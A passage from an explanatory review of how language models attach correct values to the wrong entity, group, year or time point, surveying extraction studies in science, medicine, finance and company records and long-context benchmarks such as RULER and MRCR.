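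February's results show that such a calculation can miss many swaps. The score for variables was 44%, which gives an expected 19% for pairs. The actual score for pairs was higher, at 26%, yet Tan and D'Souza found 688 swaps in the same outputs.

Adding the statistical method to the pair lowered the score only slightly in November, from 42% to 39%. If the method were an independent source of error, the expected score would be 27%. Many papers use only one or two methods, so a model that identifies the method correctly will often get it right for every pair in the paper. GPT-5.4 scored higher with the method than without it, at 44.0% against 40.9% with all papers in one prompt and 47.9% against 40.0% with one paper at a time.

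The last step, which adds the condition and the effect size, lowered the average from 39% to 30%. Binding errors are most likely at this step because the model has to match each number to the right pair. But no query covers effect sizes or conditions alone, so there is no baseline, and the drop could come from wrong links, misread numbers or missing conditions.

The claim that binding is the main difficulty has less support than the headline scores suggest. The scores for study descriptors don't support it at all, and the scores for findings could reflect either many wrong links or few. The direct counts from February are better evidence, but they cover two models from late 2025, and nobody has published the same count for GPT-5.4.

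### Statistics over many papers

In both studies, the models also had to calculate simple statistics over all the papers in a field, such as the mean sample size or the number of different variables. In November they had to write out the facts from each paper, then a merged list, and then the final answer.

| Stage (November) | Study descriptors | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Facts from each paper (F1) | 75.9% | 50.7% |
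| Merged list (F1) | 80.3% | 51.0% |
| Final answer exactly right | 39.0% | 2.3% |

For findings, GPT-5.4 was scored on 30 answers, six statistics in each of five fields. It got two right when it read one paper at a time and none when all the papers were in one prompt.

Final answers score so low because they get no partial credit. The agricultural papers, for example, have 40 distinct variables. If a model had a 95% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it would find all 40 only about 13% of the time. A single duplicate would also make the count wrong. The count also depends on a judgment about whether two slightly different names refer to the same variable.

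A mean can be even more sensitive to a single value. In February's key, the sample sizes in the nine medical papers run from 184 to 1,323,052. Their mean is about 154,600, but it falls to about 8,600 without the largest study. Tan and D'Souza found that models gave a wrong mean in over 60% of cases. They also found that the count of papers with more than 100 participants was right in only 20% of cases, although the underlying extraction had an F1 of 0.66.

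They describe this as error amplification, in which a small mistake in extraction ruins the final result. This is a problem for anyone automating a meta-analysis, but most of these statistics are poor tests of binding. If a model swaps two papers' sample sizes, the mean, the median and the count above 100 all stay the same. When these statistics are wrong, the cause must be something else, such as a missing or misread value or faulty arithmetic.

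One query does require a model to link each number to the right pair of variables, because it asks for all pairs with an effect size above 0.7 (in November, regardless of sign). In November the merged lists for this query had an average F1 of 28%. Only Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5-122B got any final answers exactly right, in 20% and 6.7% of cases respectively, both with one paper at a time.

### Evidence from other sciences

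A few other studies separate correct numbers from correct links more directly, and *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* gives the clearest case of many wrong links. Its database collects measurements of how much a voltage changes the way a crystal bends light. Such a measurement is useful only with its direction in the crystal and a note on whether the crystal was free to change shape. The extraction used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. In an earlier run of the system, 74% of the extracted numbers were right, including those in the wrong slot. Nearly half of the outputs that counted as wrong were correct numbers in the wrong slot, for example under the wrong direction. These figures imply that about a quarter of all outputs were correct numbers with a wrong link.

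This rate is high partly because a single crystal has several coefficients that differ only in a pair of index numbers, and papers write them in at least three notations. An early check of the database also found one of these coefficients listed under the name of a different electrical property.

*Can LLMs Predict Polymer Physics Just by Reading Synthesis and Processing Prose?* (2026) reports the opposite result. In a manual check of 120 randomly chosen records, every value was linked to the right polymer sample, but only 101 records (84.2%) were fully correct. The property was wrong in 11 records, the number in seven and the unit in seven. The mistakes included vague property names, missed ranges, missing units and equation-like relationships reduced to a single coefficient.

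Checking 120 records can't rule out rare errors. If about 2.5% of all records had the wrong sample, there would still be a 5% chance of finding none among 120. The check also covered only records the system had produced, so it didn't measure what the system missed.

*LitXBench* comes closest to separating the extraction of measurements from linking them to materials. It contains 1,426 measurements from 19 papers about alloys. The models tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. When models only had to extract individual measurements, the best F1 was 0.95. When they also had to assign each measurement to the right material, the best F1 for measurements was 0.74. In a third test, models received the correct measurements and only had to sort them into materials. The best overall score was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the full task.

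Models did each step fairly well but did much worse when they had to do both at once. The third test is scored differently from the first because it also covers the alloys' processing steps and structure, so the figures don't combine into an exact rate of wrong links. The full task also requires more output, which gives a model more chances to leave something out. Still, a 21-point drop on the same kind of measurement is stronger evidence of a linking problem than the November scores for pairs of variables.

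Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate entity. One of the alloy papers describes two materials with the same composition that the researchers made under different pressures. A system that identifies materials by composition will merge them and lose the link between each material and its measurements. *LitXBench* gives this as a likely reason why KnowMat2, a multi-step extraction system, had an F1 of only 0.27 for measurements with GPT-5.2, compared with 0.65 for GPT-5.2 without KnowMat2.

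### Newer models

*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, August 2026) covers the newest models in any of these tests. The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through the ordinary web interfaces. The models had to find how strongly calcium binds to troponin, a protein that controls the contraction of heart muscle, in 18 papers, some of them from the 1980s. They read the papers one at a time with a detailed prompt from an expert, and the researchers ran each extraction five times.

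GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the fields right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Opus 4.7 90.6%. Each result had seven fields: two forms of the binding strength, the species, the temperature, the magnesium concentration, the measurement method and the preparation, which is the form of the protein the researchers used, such as the isolated molecule or a whole muscle fibre.

The seven models got the two numbers for binding strength right in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but got the preparation right in only 80.7%. Accuracy on the numbers is lower in a separate average, at 97.1% for the top three models and 93.0% for the others, apparently because that average also counts results that a model left out. So even recent models that almost always find the right number may not identify what it describes.

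Some of these mistakes are probably not binding errors, because a model has to name the preparation from a brief methods section with outdated terms and may choose the wrong category. But in the hardest papers, the models also had to keep measurements at different magnesium concentrations separate, and some papers reported the same quantity obtained by two methods. Scores on these papers varied widely between models. On one, Opus 4.7 scored 0% and Kimi K2.6, which was weaker overall, scored 94.3%. On another, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 17.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

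The overall figures make the output look cleaner than it was. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5's field score of 95.7% would mean that it got all seven fields right in about 74% of results. The accuracy scores also cover only the results in the answer key. For each of those, GPT-5.5 listed an average of 2.7 others, and Kimi K2.6 listed 3.6. These extra results came from the papers but did not answer the question, so a researcher would still have to filter them out.

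Human experts make binding errors too. The original answer key came from a 2006 review by specialists. When nearly all the models' answers differed from the key on the same point, Romanov and colleagues went back to the papers and found several mistakes in the review. In some cases, the specialists had linked a measurement to the wrong magnesium concentration.

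## Do the same errors appear in clinical, financial and company documents?

The same errors do appear in these documents, but most applied studies report only overall accuracy or group wrong links with other wrong values. Even studies that sort errors by type usually give only an upper limit on how often wrong links occur. In a test on sepsis trials, for example, 0.5 to 7.5% of the outcome figures that models filled in fell into an error category that includes values from the wrong treatment group. The most direct evidence from finance is a small vendor test of two models, in which accuracy fell by 5 points for one model and 10 for the other when similar statements from other years appeared beside the right one.

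### Wrong groups and time points in clinical trials

A clinical trial divides its patients into groups, called arms, which get different treatments. If a trial has three arms and counts deaths at four time points, once for all patients and once for those who completed the treatment, it reports 24 death counts. A reviewer may need only two of them. The other 22 could be mistaken for those two because they come from the same paper and are the same type of number.

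Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, tested three models on 36 studies used in a Japanese sepsis guideline. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from the first half of 2024, had to extract 14 background items per study and a varying number of outcomes, such as deaths. Two reviewers sorted the errors into missing, incorrect, fabricated and other data. "Incorrect" covers values from the wrong population, outcome, time point, treatment group or analysis set (the patients included in a calculation). This category is close to one for binding errors, but it also includes any other data extracted incorrectly from the paper, such as a misread digit.

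Each model had 208 outcome cells to fill. These are the error counts for the first session with the standard prompt:

| Model | Missing | Incorrect | Fabricated | Other | Incorrect, as a share of cells not missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 7.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 136 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6.9% |

The last column excludes missing cells because a model can't link a value wrongly if it gives no value. Omissions were a much bigger problem for these models than wrong links. Asking the models to review and improve their answers barely changed the number of incorrect cells, which came to 10, 2 and 5.

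The error counts are rough. A model's outcome data matched across three sessions only 45 to 66% of the time. The two reviewers also disagreed about whether an outcome cell contained an error in 13 to 24% of cases, depending on the model, so there were more disputed cells than incorrect ones. A third reviewer settled the disagreements.

For background items, 3 to 5% of all 504 cells were incorrect, and Claude and Gemini had more incorrect cells than missing ones. But many of these items are descriptions, such as eligibility criteria, and the reviewers accepted an answer if about 80% of it was right. A mostly correct description with a wrong link in it could therefore be counted as correct.

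Other medical tests score whether models link entities correctly, but don't separate linking errors from other errors. *Prompting large language models to extract chemical‒disease relation precisely and comprehensively* (Chen, Zhang and Wang, 2025) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on 200 PubMed articles. The models had to find pairs of chemicals and diseases and state whether the chemical caused or treated the disease. GPT-4 had the best F1, 87%, but it had also helped to annotate the answer key of 778 relations. An output counts as wrong if the chemical, the disease or the relation is wrong, so the score doesn't show how many real chemicals the models paired with the wrong disease.

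Plain extraction gave an F1 of about 50%. Merging different names for the same thing raised it by about 20 points, and adding a list of entities from an older, specialised program raised it by about 10 more. Both steps help with names and recognition. Prompting the model to go through the chemicals and match each one to its diseases made no clear difference, so much of the original shortfall was probably not due to linking errors.

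### One trial's results under another trial's name

Summarizing many trials creates a different risk, because the competing values come from separate papers. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which they call "GPT", to propose updates to a German treatment guideline for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of blood cancers. In this test, run in August 2025, both models could search the web and had to find the new trials themselves.

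Specialists found 62 errors in GPT's draft and 36 in Gemini's. GPT gave the wrong study data in 15 cases. This class includes what Knauer and colleagues call "chimera" errors, in which the results of one real trial appear under the name of another. The class also covers other mistakes, so chimeras may account for only a small share of the 15. GPT also cited 12 studies that don't exist, which the researchers counted separately as hallucinations.

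A separate check of the drafts' statistical results narrows the range a little. GPT's draft stated 26 results, such as median survival times, and 16 were correct, meaning that both the number and its clinical context matched the original study. The other ten were wrong, so at least some of the 15 cases of wrong data probably concerned something else, such as patient numbers. Gemini's draft got 20 of 23 results right.

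Some binding errors may also have been counted under another class. GPT consistently swapped the first and last authors when it cited studies, and Knauer and colleagues counted these as citation errors. Both names are on the cited paper, so by the definition used here these are role reversals, although they would not affect a patient's treatment.

The same GPT model scored 99.2% when it extracted data on one named trial at a time, across 80 trials. The contrast with 16 out of 26 suggests that combining trials causes errors, but the two tests differ in other ways. The single-trial test gave half credit for near misses, including patient numbers within 5% of the right figure. It also asked for facts such as the journal and year, which are easier to get right than a survival time for a particular group of patients.

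GPT's accuracy also fell within the draft, from 11 of 13 results in the first half to 5 of 13 in the second. If both halves were equally difficult, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. But a guideline goes through its topics in order, so the second half covers different treatments and trials, which may be harder. Knauer and colleagues call the decline "attention dilution" and note that it could have other technical causes. We can't tell which explanation is right from one draft per model.

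### Human reviewers make mistakes too

In *Data Extraction Errors in Meta-analyses That Use Standardized Mean Differences* (2007), Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues recalculated the results of two trials from each of 27 published meta-analyses. In ten of the meta-analyses, they could not reproduce the published result for at least one of the two trials. Common mistakes included wrong patient numbers and effects with the wrong sign. A wrong sign, like swapping the two arms, attributes the treatment's benefit to the control group.

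These figures can't be compared directly with the error rates for models because Gøtzsche and colleagues counted meta-analyses with a mistake, while Oami and colleagues counted individual cells. If 2% of cells are wrong and each calculation uses 20 cells, for instance, about a third of the calculations will contain an error.

The study by Oami and colleagues could have measured the human error rate for the same cells, but its final comparison treated the human extractors as correct by definition. At least two people had extracted the reference data, and when the evaluation exposed a human mistake, the researchers went back to the paper and corrected the reference. This made the models' scores more accurate.

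Knauer and colleagues used Gemini and GPT to check 28 recently updated cancer guidelines that experts had written and reviewed, then verified what the models flagged. Most of the guidelines contained content errors. One had a faulty formula for a leukaemia risk score that could have put a high-risk patient in the low-risk group. The models also flagged text that confused the units of different biomarkers. Nobody reread all 28 guidelines in full, so the number of errors that both the experts and the models missed is unknown.

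### Financial statements from the wrong year

Companies and governments publish statements every year with the same headings and new figures, so a model asked for one year's figure can easily return another's. Seekr, which sells AI software, tested this on US Treasury statements. *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026) reports the results for 80 questions and two models from late 2024.

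| What the model received | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the right statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The right statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all statements returned | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The first two rows are the most useful to compare because the right statement was present in both. Llama's correct answers fell from 76 to 68, and Qwen's from 74 to 70. Seekr traced which document had shaped each answer and concluded that the models had sometimes used the wrong year's statement. Chance could explain Qwen's loss of four correct answers, but it is a less likely explanation for Llama's loss of eight.

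The third row tests *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program picks documents from a collection and the model answers from them. Seekr attributes most of the large drop to searches that picked the wrong statement, so this row mostly measures search errors rather than binding errors. Its accuracy figure also covers only the questions that got an answer, not all 80.

Both failures give the user a real figure from the wrong year, but they have different causes. If the search returns only the 2022 statement and the question is about 2023, the model never had the right figure. It could still have detected the wrong date and declined to answer, so the error is not entirely the search program's fault. If both statements are in the prompt, the model has linked the question to the wrong figure, and only this case tests binding within a prompt.

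Seekr's test is limited because a vendor ran it, it has only 80 questions, and the models were two years old when it was published. But it is better designed to find wrong links than many larger tests, because it adds competing statements while keeping the correct one.

*Fin-RATE* (2026) reports overall accuracy for 17 models. Compared with questions about a single document, average accuracy was 18.6% lower on questions that follow a company over time and 14.35% lower on questions that compare companies. These drops could come from mixing up years or companies, but such questions also require more reading and reasoning. Not every model showed the drop. The highest-ranked model, GPT-5 with web search, scored about 43 to 44% on all three kinds of question. Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, fell from 57.5% on single documents to 3.3% on comparisons between companies. A drop that large suggests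 that it failed at the task as a whole rather than just confusing a few names.

Sporer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, attributes 48.9% of all failures to information retrieval. This agrees with Seekr's finding that the search step causes more errors than the reading step, but Sporer's figure does not separate wrong links from answers the system never found.

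A model can also get a correct answer from the wrong source. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues (2026) point out in *FinRank* that similar facts recur in different sections of a company's filing, in its filings for other years and in those of comparable firms. Suppose two companies both report 1,200 employees, and a model takes the number from the wrong company's filing. A test that checks only the number will count the answer as correct, but the same mistake will produce a wrong answer to a question where the companies' numbers differ. *FinRank* therefore also requires systems to identify evidence for the right company, period and context.

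### Company archives

Questions about a company's internal documents often depend on who did what and when. *CorporateBench* (Hamilton, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such questions using archives of emails, agendas, meeting minutes and calendar entries from four fictional companies.

| Company | Employees | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Zenith | 12 | 353 |
| StreamVibe | 122 | 3,925 |
| Biocure | 1,110 | 26,492 |
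| Pound | 10,210 | 232,692 |

A program first simulates 90 days at each company, during which people get tasks, attend meetings and change positions. The documents are written after the simulation, so the right answer to every question is known. Time matters as much here as in the Treasury statements. If an employee changes departments in week six, both departments are correct values for the same attribute, and which one answers the question depends on the date.

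*CorporateBench* has 3,000 main questions, 750 per company. Models answer them either by searching the documents, with ten documents per search, or by querying a database of the true facts. The database already states how people, departments and tasks are related, and when. If a model does much better with the database, many of its errors with the documents must come from searching or reading them, but the difference doesn't show how many come from each.

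The scoring doesn't isolate binding errors either. Single answers must match the key exactly, and lists get partial credit. A separate task, in which models extract the people, projects and relationships from every document, has one F1 score for entities and others for relationships. A high entity score with a low relationship score would suggest wrong links but wouldn't prove them, because omitted relationships also lower the relationship score.

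Larger archives contain more people and projects to confuse, and also more documents to search. A lower score for Pound than for Zenith would therefore not show that competing entities caused the difference. Testing that would require keeping the number of documents the same and varying how similar the employees and projects in them are.

*Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also uses documents generated from known facts, with consistent links between entities across documents. It tested 31 models on inputs of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The best models exceeded 80% accuracy at 32,000 tokens and did worse on longer inputs. These scores again measure overall accuracy, and some questions require adding up facts from several documents, so longer inputs can cause errors for reasons other than binding.

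*DECODEM* (2026) tested current leading models on the documents that set out how a corporation is governed, and found that they extracted legally meaningful information with high accuracy. The result doesn't show how many of the remaining errors are rules attributed to the wrong company.

### Molecules and their parameters

In chemistry, a number is useful only when linked to its substance and its place in the molecule. In *Toward Autonomous Extraction and Building of Machine-Readable Molecular Models from Publications*, Fleckenstein, Rodin and colleagues (2026) studied *force fields*, the sets of numbers a simulation uses to calculate how molecules attract and repel each other. Each molecule consists of several sites, each with its own position, mass, size and charge. If the values of two sites are swapped, the simulation may still run, but it will simulate a molecule that doesn't exist.

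The researchers used five models to extract 114 force fields from 21 papers, and ran the extraction three times with each model. The papers date from 1979 to 2018, and each force field has between 6 and 74 parameters. Most of the models were from 2025, and the oldest, GPT-4o, was from 2024.

| Model | Correct values | Incorrect values | Missing values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7,859 | 231 | 76 |
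| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7,838 | 310 | 18 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7,719 | 420 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7,168 | 336 | 662 |
| GPT-4o | 5,614 | 401 | 2,151 |

Across all five models, 63% of the errors were missing values, but that average is misleading because GPT-4o alone produced almost three-quarters of the omissions. Incorrect values made up about three-quarters of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors and 95% of Claude Sonnet 4's. The better models in this test rarely omitted values, but this is a mixed improvement for users because a wrong value is harder to notice than a missing one.

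Gemini 2.5 Pro got 96.2% of all parameter values right, and every value right in 71% of the files. A force field has about 24 parameters on average, so if the errors were independent, only about 40% of the files would be free of errors. The errors must therefore cluster, with several in some files and none in most. Swaps could cause this, but so could misunderstanding how a paper describes a molecule's shape, because that affects many coordinates at once. Some papers gave only distances and angles, so the models had to work out the coordinates.

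Fleckenstein and colleagues sorted all 4,632 errors into eight types, none of which covers a correct value in the wrong place. The largest type after missing values is "numeric value mismatch", with 469 cases. Their example is a mass of 127.91 that a model gave as 36.46. These are the molar masses of hydrogen iodide and hydrogen chloride, and the source paper describes three molecular models, so the model may well have given one molecule the mass of another. However, papers often don't state the masses, and a model then has to supply them from its training, so the wrong number need not have come from the text. For the other 468 cases, one would have to look up each wrong number in its paper to see whether it belongs to another molecule or site.

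One of the 21 papers contains 62 of the 114 force fields and has by far the most competing molecules. When the researchers left this paper out, the scores of the three best models fell slightly, so these models did better on it than on the average paper. The two weaker models had more trouble with it, mostly because they failed to detect the dipoles, which describe how charge is distributed in a molecule. Evidently, having many similar entities is not enough to cause errors in a strong model if the paper presents them in a regular form.

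### What makes these documents difficult

Financial reports repeat the same template many times. artefactory's *LEDGER*, a collection of 6,100 annual reports, has about 30 financial indicators for each company and year. The median report has 115 pages, or about 104,000 tokens. Reports usually print the previous year's figures next to the current ones, so for many indicators even a single report contains at least one other value that a model could confuse with the right one. A collection of ten years' reports would contain ten values for each indicator under the same heading. The wording around a figure then does little to distinguish it from the others, so the model has to rely on the date, which may appear only at the top of a column or on the cover.

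In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), an artificial archive of 500,000 company documents, the same person can appear under a full name, an online handle or a job title. A model may read two documents correctly and still fail to connect them because it doesn't recognise that "the finance lead" in one is the person named in the other. It may also link a job title to the wrong person if the title has passed from one employee to another. Clinical trial papers can cause a similar problem by introducing a group as "patients receiving 50 mg" and later calling it "group B".

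Tables add a further difficulty because they separate values from the labels that explain them. Thomson Reuters' *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* describes models that read a figure correctly but miss the note that all amounts are in thousands or millions. A model that misses the note reports $5,200 when the company earned $5.2 million. It loses the link between a value and its unit, even though no second company or year is involved. Models made more mistakes with larger and more complex companies, and more in footnotes than in the main statements.

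Scale errors almost disappeared when models read the same filings in XBRL, a machine-readable format that labels every figure and gives all amounts in plain dollars. The companies and figures were the same in both formats, so these errors came largely from the distance between a figure and its label on the page.

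## Why do models that pass long-context tests still mix up entities?

Most long-context tests check whether a model can find something in a long text, and the simplest ones contain nothing it could confuse with the target. A model can score 100% on such a test and still attach an odds ratio to the wrong drug, because choosing the right one also requires rejecting the other odds ratios in the document. Harder tests add similar items, and the best models of late 2026 pass some of those too, but each test covers only some of the things that make it difficult to link values to the right entities.

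Input length can't fully explain why models mix up entities. GPT-5.4 scored below 50% on Tan and colleagues' six-part records even when it read one research paper at a time, which fills less than 2% of its context window.

### From one needle to eight

In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the tester hides one distinctive sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks the model about it. For example, the tester might hide the odds ratio for drug A in a cookbook. No other sentence mentions a drug or a ratio, so the model can find the right one by topic alone. Mai and Attia note in *HELM Long Context* (September 2025) that earlier long-context models failed even this kind of task.

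RULER, a set of 13 tasks that Cheng-Ping Hsieh and colleagues published in 2024, adds competitors in stages. In the basic version, the model has to find a sentence that gives a "magic number" for a word, such as 9931280 for "hollow". A harder version adds magic numbers for other words, such as "golden" and "silver", and the model has to return the one that goes with "hollow". An even harder version replaces the filler text with such sentences, so nearly every line contains a competitor. Other versions ask for the numbers of several words at once, or for all the numbers given for one word.

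Long-context tests that pair several words with numbers do test binding, but the links are easy to follow. Each word is in the same short sentence as its number, and the words look nothing alike, so a model can search for a word such as "hollow" and copy the number that follows. In a research paper, the drug's name may be in a table heading, the odds ratio six rows down, and the age group in a footnote.

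Real documents also may not contain the answer. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) adapted RULER to 26 languages and added versions in which the needle may be missing. A model that always returns a number will be wrong whenever the needle is missing.

In OpenAI's MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), the texts that compete with the right answer are nearly identical to it. The input is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short texts and makes some requests several times, such as one for a poem about tapirs. At the end, the model has to reproduce, say, the second tapir poem, with a random string in front of it. All the tapir poems answer the same request, so the model has to keep track of their order. In the version with eight needles, the right poem has seven competitors.

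A program scores the output by its similarity to the right poem, or gives it zero if the random string is missing. A model that returns the wrong tapir poem can therefore earn some credit for text the two poems share. The average score also doesn't show which type of error the model made. A score of 74% could mean that the model chose the wrong poem about a quarter of the time, or that it chose the right one and copied it badly.

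Scores on the eight-needle version rose quickly during 2026. The GPT-6 Astra score below comes from software developer Simon Willison, and the others come from the vendor blog CodingFleet. All are for inputs of 512,000 to one million tokens.

| Model | MRCR score, eight needles |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, so the test can't measure further progress at that length. Newer models don't always score higher, though. CodingFleet reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at one million tokens, more than twice its successor's score.

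Developers choose which tests to report, which makes their scores hard to compare. Mai and Attia therefore ran ten models from five organisations on the same five tasks, with 100 inputs per task, each at most about 128,000 tokens long. One task was MRCR, and two used whole novels with the main characters renamed so that models couldn't answer from memory. The other two came from RULER and mixed the passages needed for an answer with others from the same collection. This is milder competition than in MRCR, because most of the added passages are about something else. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Llama 4 family, which are now old.

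Even a perfect MRCR score leaves much of the problem untested. The model has to distinguish the right poem from seven others, while a research paper can report dozens of effect sizes. It also only has to choose one item and copy it, whereas filling in a record requires several fields that may come from different parts of a document. Nothing in the conversation changes, so the model doesn't have to keep track of updates.

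### Distance between related facts

A report may name drug A on page 2 and give its odds ratio on page 40. *Lost in the Distance* (Wang, Kojima and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such separation matters by inserting unrelated sentences between two related pieces of information. It also placed unrelated sentences at the edges of the text, where they add length but don't separate the two pieces.

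Performance fell sharply when text separated the facts the model had to connect, and fell further as the gap grew, while text at the edges had little effect. This pattern held whether the model had to connect a fact with something earlier or later, in both causal reasoning and knowledge extraction.

This comparison separates the effect of distance from that of length, because if only length mattered, the added sentences would cause as many errors wherever they were placed. The five models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1.5, all from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how far apart two facts can be before a current model fails to link them. The result also concerns the gap between two facts, which is a different problem from models' imprecise lookup of items in the middle of a list.

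### The number of links to recover

The tests so far require a model to find one item or one connection. In *Can an LLM Induce a Graph?*, Yousuf, Khatri and colleagues (2025) asked models to recover many connections. They drew their material from two fictional intelligence cases written to train analysts. Each input consists of short paragraphs about individual people. Some of these people are connected, for instance because they belong to the same organisation or took part in the same activity, but the text never lists the connections, so the model has to infer them. Paragraphs about unconnected people act as distractors.

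The researchers measured performance with a score they call *memory drift*, which runs from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for complete failure:

$$\text{drift} = 1 - \max\left(0,\ \frac{2\,TP - 0.5\,FP - FN}{2P}\right)$$

*TP* is the number of correct links in the output, *FP* the number of wrong links, *FN* the number of missed links, and *P* the number of links in the answer key. If the key has three links and the model finds two and adds no wrong ones, the fraction is (4 − 1)/6 and drift is 0.5.

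A high drift score doesn't necessarily mean that the model mixed people up, because the formula penalises omissions much more than wrong links. Suppose the key has two links and the model finds one. If it leaves out the other, drift is 0.75. If it gives a wrong link instead, drift rises only to 0.875. Drift reaches its maximum of 1 once a model misses two-thirds of the links, even if every link it lists is right.

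| Model | Input length at which drift starts to rise | Number of links per input it can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 | about 2,500 tokens | up to 7 |
| GPT-4o | about 2,000 tokens | up to 5 |
| Llama 3 | about 1,800 tokens | about 5 |
| Mistral 7B | under 1,000 tokens | fewer than 3 |

These limits are much smaller than the models' context windows. OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, did no better than GPT-4o, and did worse on inputs over 2,000 tokens. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not help either.

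Inputs with many links had higher drift even when they were short, so the number of links made the task harder independently of length. Inputs with few links started with less drift, but it rose faster as the inputs got longer. The effect of length is less clear, because Yousuf and colleagues attribute the decline both to longer inputs and to connected people being further apart.

Most of the errors were omissions. As the texts got longer, GPT-4o's recall fell but its precision stayed high. It also left out far more values than it got wrong on the sepsis trials and force fields. The test is good evidence that these older models missed links in fairly short texts, but weak evidence that they replaced them with wrong ones.

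### Old values that interfere with new ones

A patient's record might give a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. All three are correct values of the same attribute for the same patient. If someone asks for the latest reading and the model answers 128, it has linked a real value to the wrong time.

In psychology, *proactive interference* means that older information makes newer information harder to remember. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a standard psychology experiment to test for it in language models. The input is a stream of updates to 46 categories, or keys. For example, the value of "visual art" may change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat. The updates to different keys are shuffled together, and at the end the model has to give the latest value of each key. The instructions name the keys to track both before and after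 the stream.

The number of updates per key ranged from 3 to 400. Accuracy fell in all the models, which dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and it dropped by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. It fell more slowly in larger models. With 400 updates per key, the largest models were still fairly accurate, while accuracy had dropped to zero in all but one of the medium-sized models.

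Most wrong answers were older values of the right key. With few updates, they tended to come from just before the final value. With more updates, they came from further back. At the highest update counts, many came from the start of the stream, and the models also returned more values that had never appeared in it.

More updates also make the input longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second test that kept the stream of updates fixed. All 46 keys received the same number of updates, either 125 or 350, and only the number of keys in the question varied. Llama 4 Maverick got almost everything right when it had to report two keys, but less than 5% when it had to report all 46.

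The stream had the same length in both cases, so length can't explain the drop. Wang and Sun conclude that the keys compete for a limited capacity to resist interference. But the stream also contained at least 124 old values for each key in both cases. The model could still find the latest values of two keys, yet it couldn't give the latest values of 46 keys in one answer. The failure may have as much to do with producing many links at once as with old values. A model that fills in a whole table from a paper also has to produce many links at once.

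Longer values also lowered accuracy. In a test with 20 updates per key, Wang and Sun lengthened each value by joining several words. Every model fell below 40% accuracy when the values went from one word to ten. It is hard to say whether these are binding errors, because a model can choose the right value and still miscopy one of its ten words.

Among 30 openly available models, model size was a significant predictor of how well a model resisted interference, but context window length was not. Together they explained only 26% of the variation, so other differences between the models mattered more. The comparison left out models that reason at length because they took too long to run.

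*LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compares this effect with *retroactive interference*, in which newer information makes older information harder to recall. In all 39 models tested, old values interfered more with recall of new ones than the reverse. The average difference was large (1.73 standard deviations). People who learn pairs of words typically show the opposite pattern. Invented values made up less than 1% of responses, so nearly all of the models' wrong values came from the text. More than 97% of the wrong answers showed no sign of uncertainty, which makes them hard for a user to notice.

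In these experiments, each update is a separate line that names its key. Novels are less tidy. Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025), in *Too Long, Didn’t Model*, asked seven models from early 2025 for the last known location of every character in 40 novels, and also for a summary with one sentence per chapter. They compared each model's answers for a whole novel with the answers the same model gave when it read one chapter at a time. These are the results for GPT-4.1, where 1 means that the two sets of answers agree completely:

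| Length of novel | Summary | Characters' locations |
|---|---|---|
| Under 32,000 tokens | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Over 128,000 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The summaries stayed stable as the novels got longer, but agreement on locations fell. A model can evidently follow the plot of a long book and still be inconsistent about where the characters are. The two columns use different measures of similarity, so only the trends are comparable. Random pairs score 0.27 for summaries and zero for locations.

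The low scores for locations, even in short novels, don't prove that the models were wrong. There was no answer key, so the scores measured whether a model's two answers matched. A model would lose points for writing "London" in one answer and "the house in Baker Street" in the other, but could get full marks for giving the same wrong answer twice.

Some questions covered only the first part of a novel. For these, removing the later chapters improved the results, most of all when the novel was long and the question covered only a small part of it. Later chapters give newer locations for the same characters, but removing them also shortens the input, so either change could explain the improvement.

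### When the same problem comes in different words

In November 2026 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released a benchmark that separates several kinds of change. Its announcement, *StateBench* (2026), gives the example of a mystery novel in which John gives Mary a knife just before a murder. A reader who misses that sentence will suspect the wrong person.

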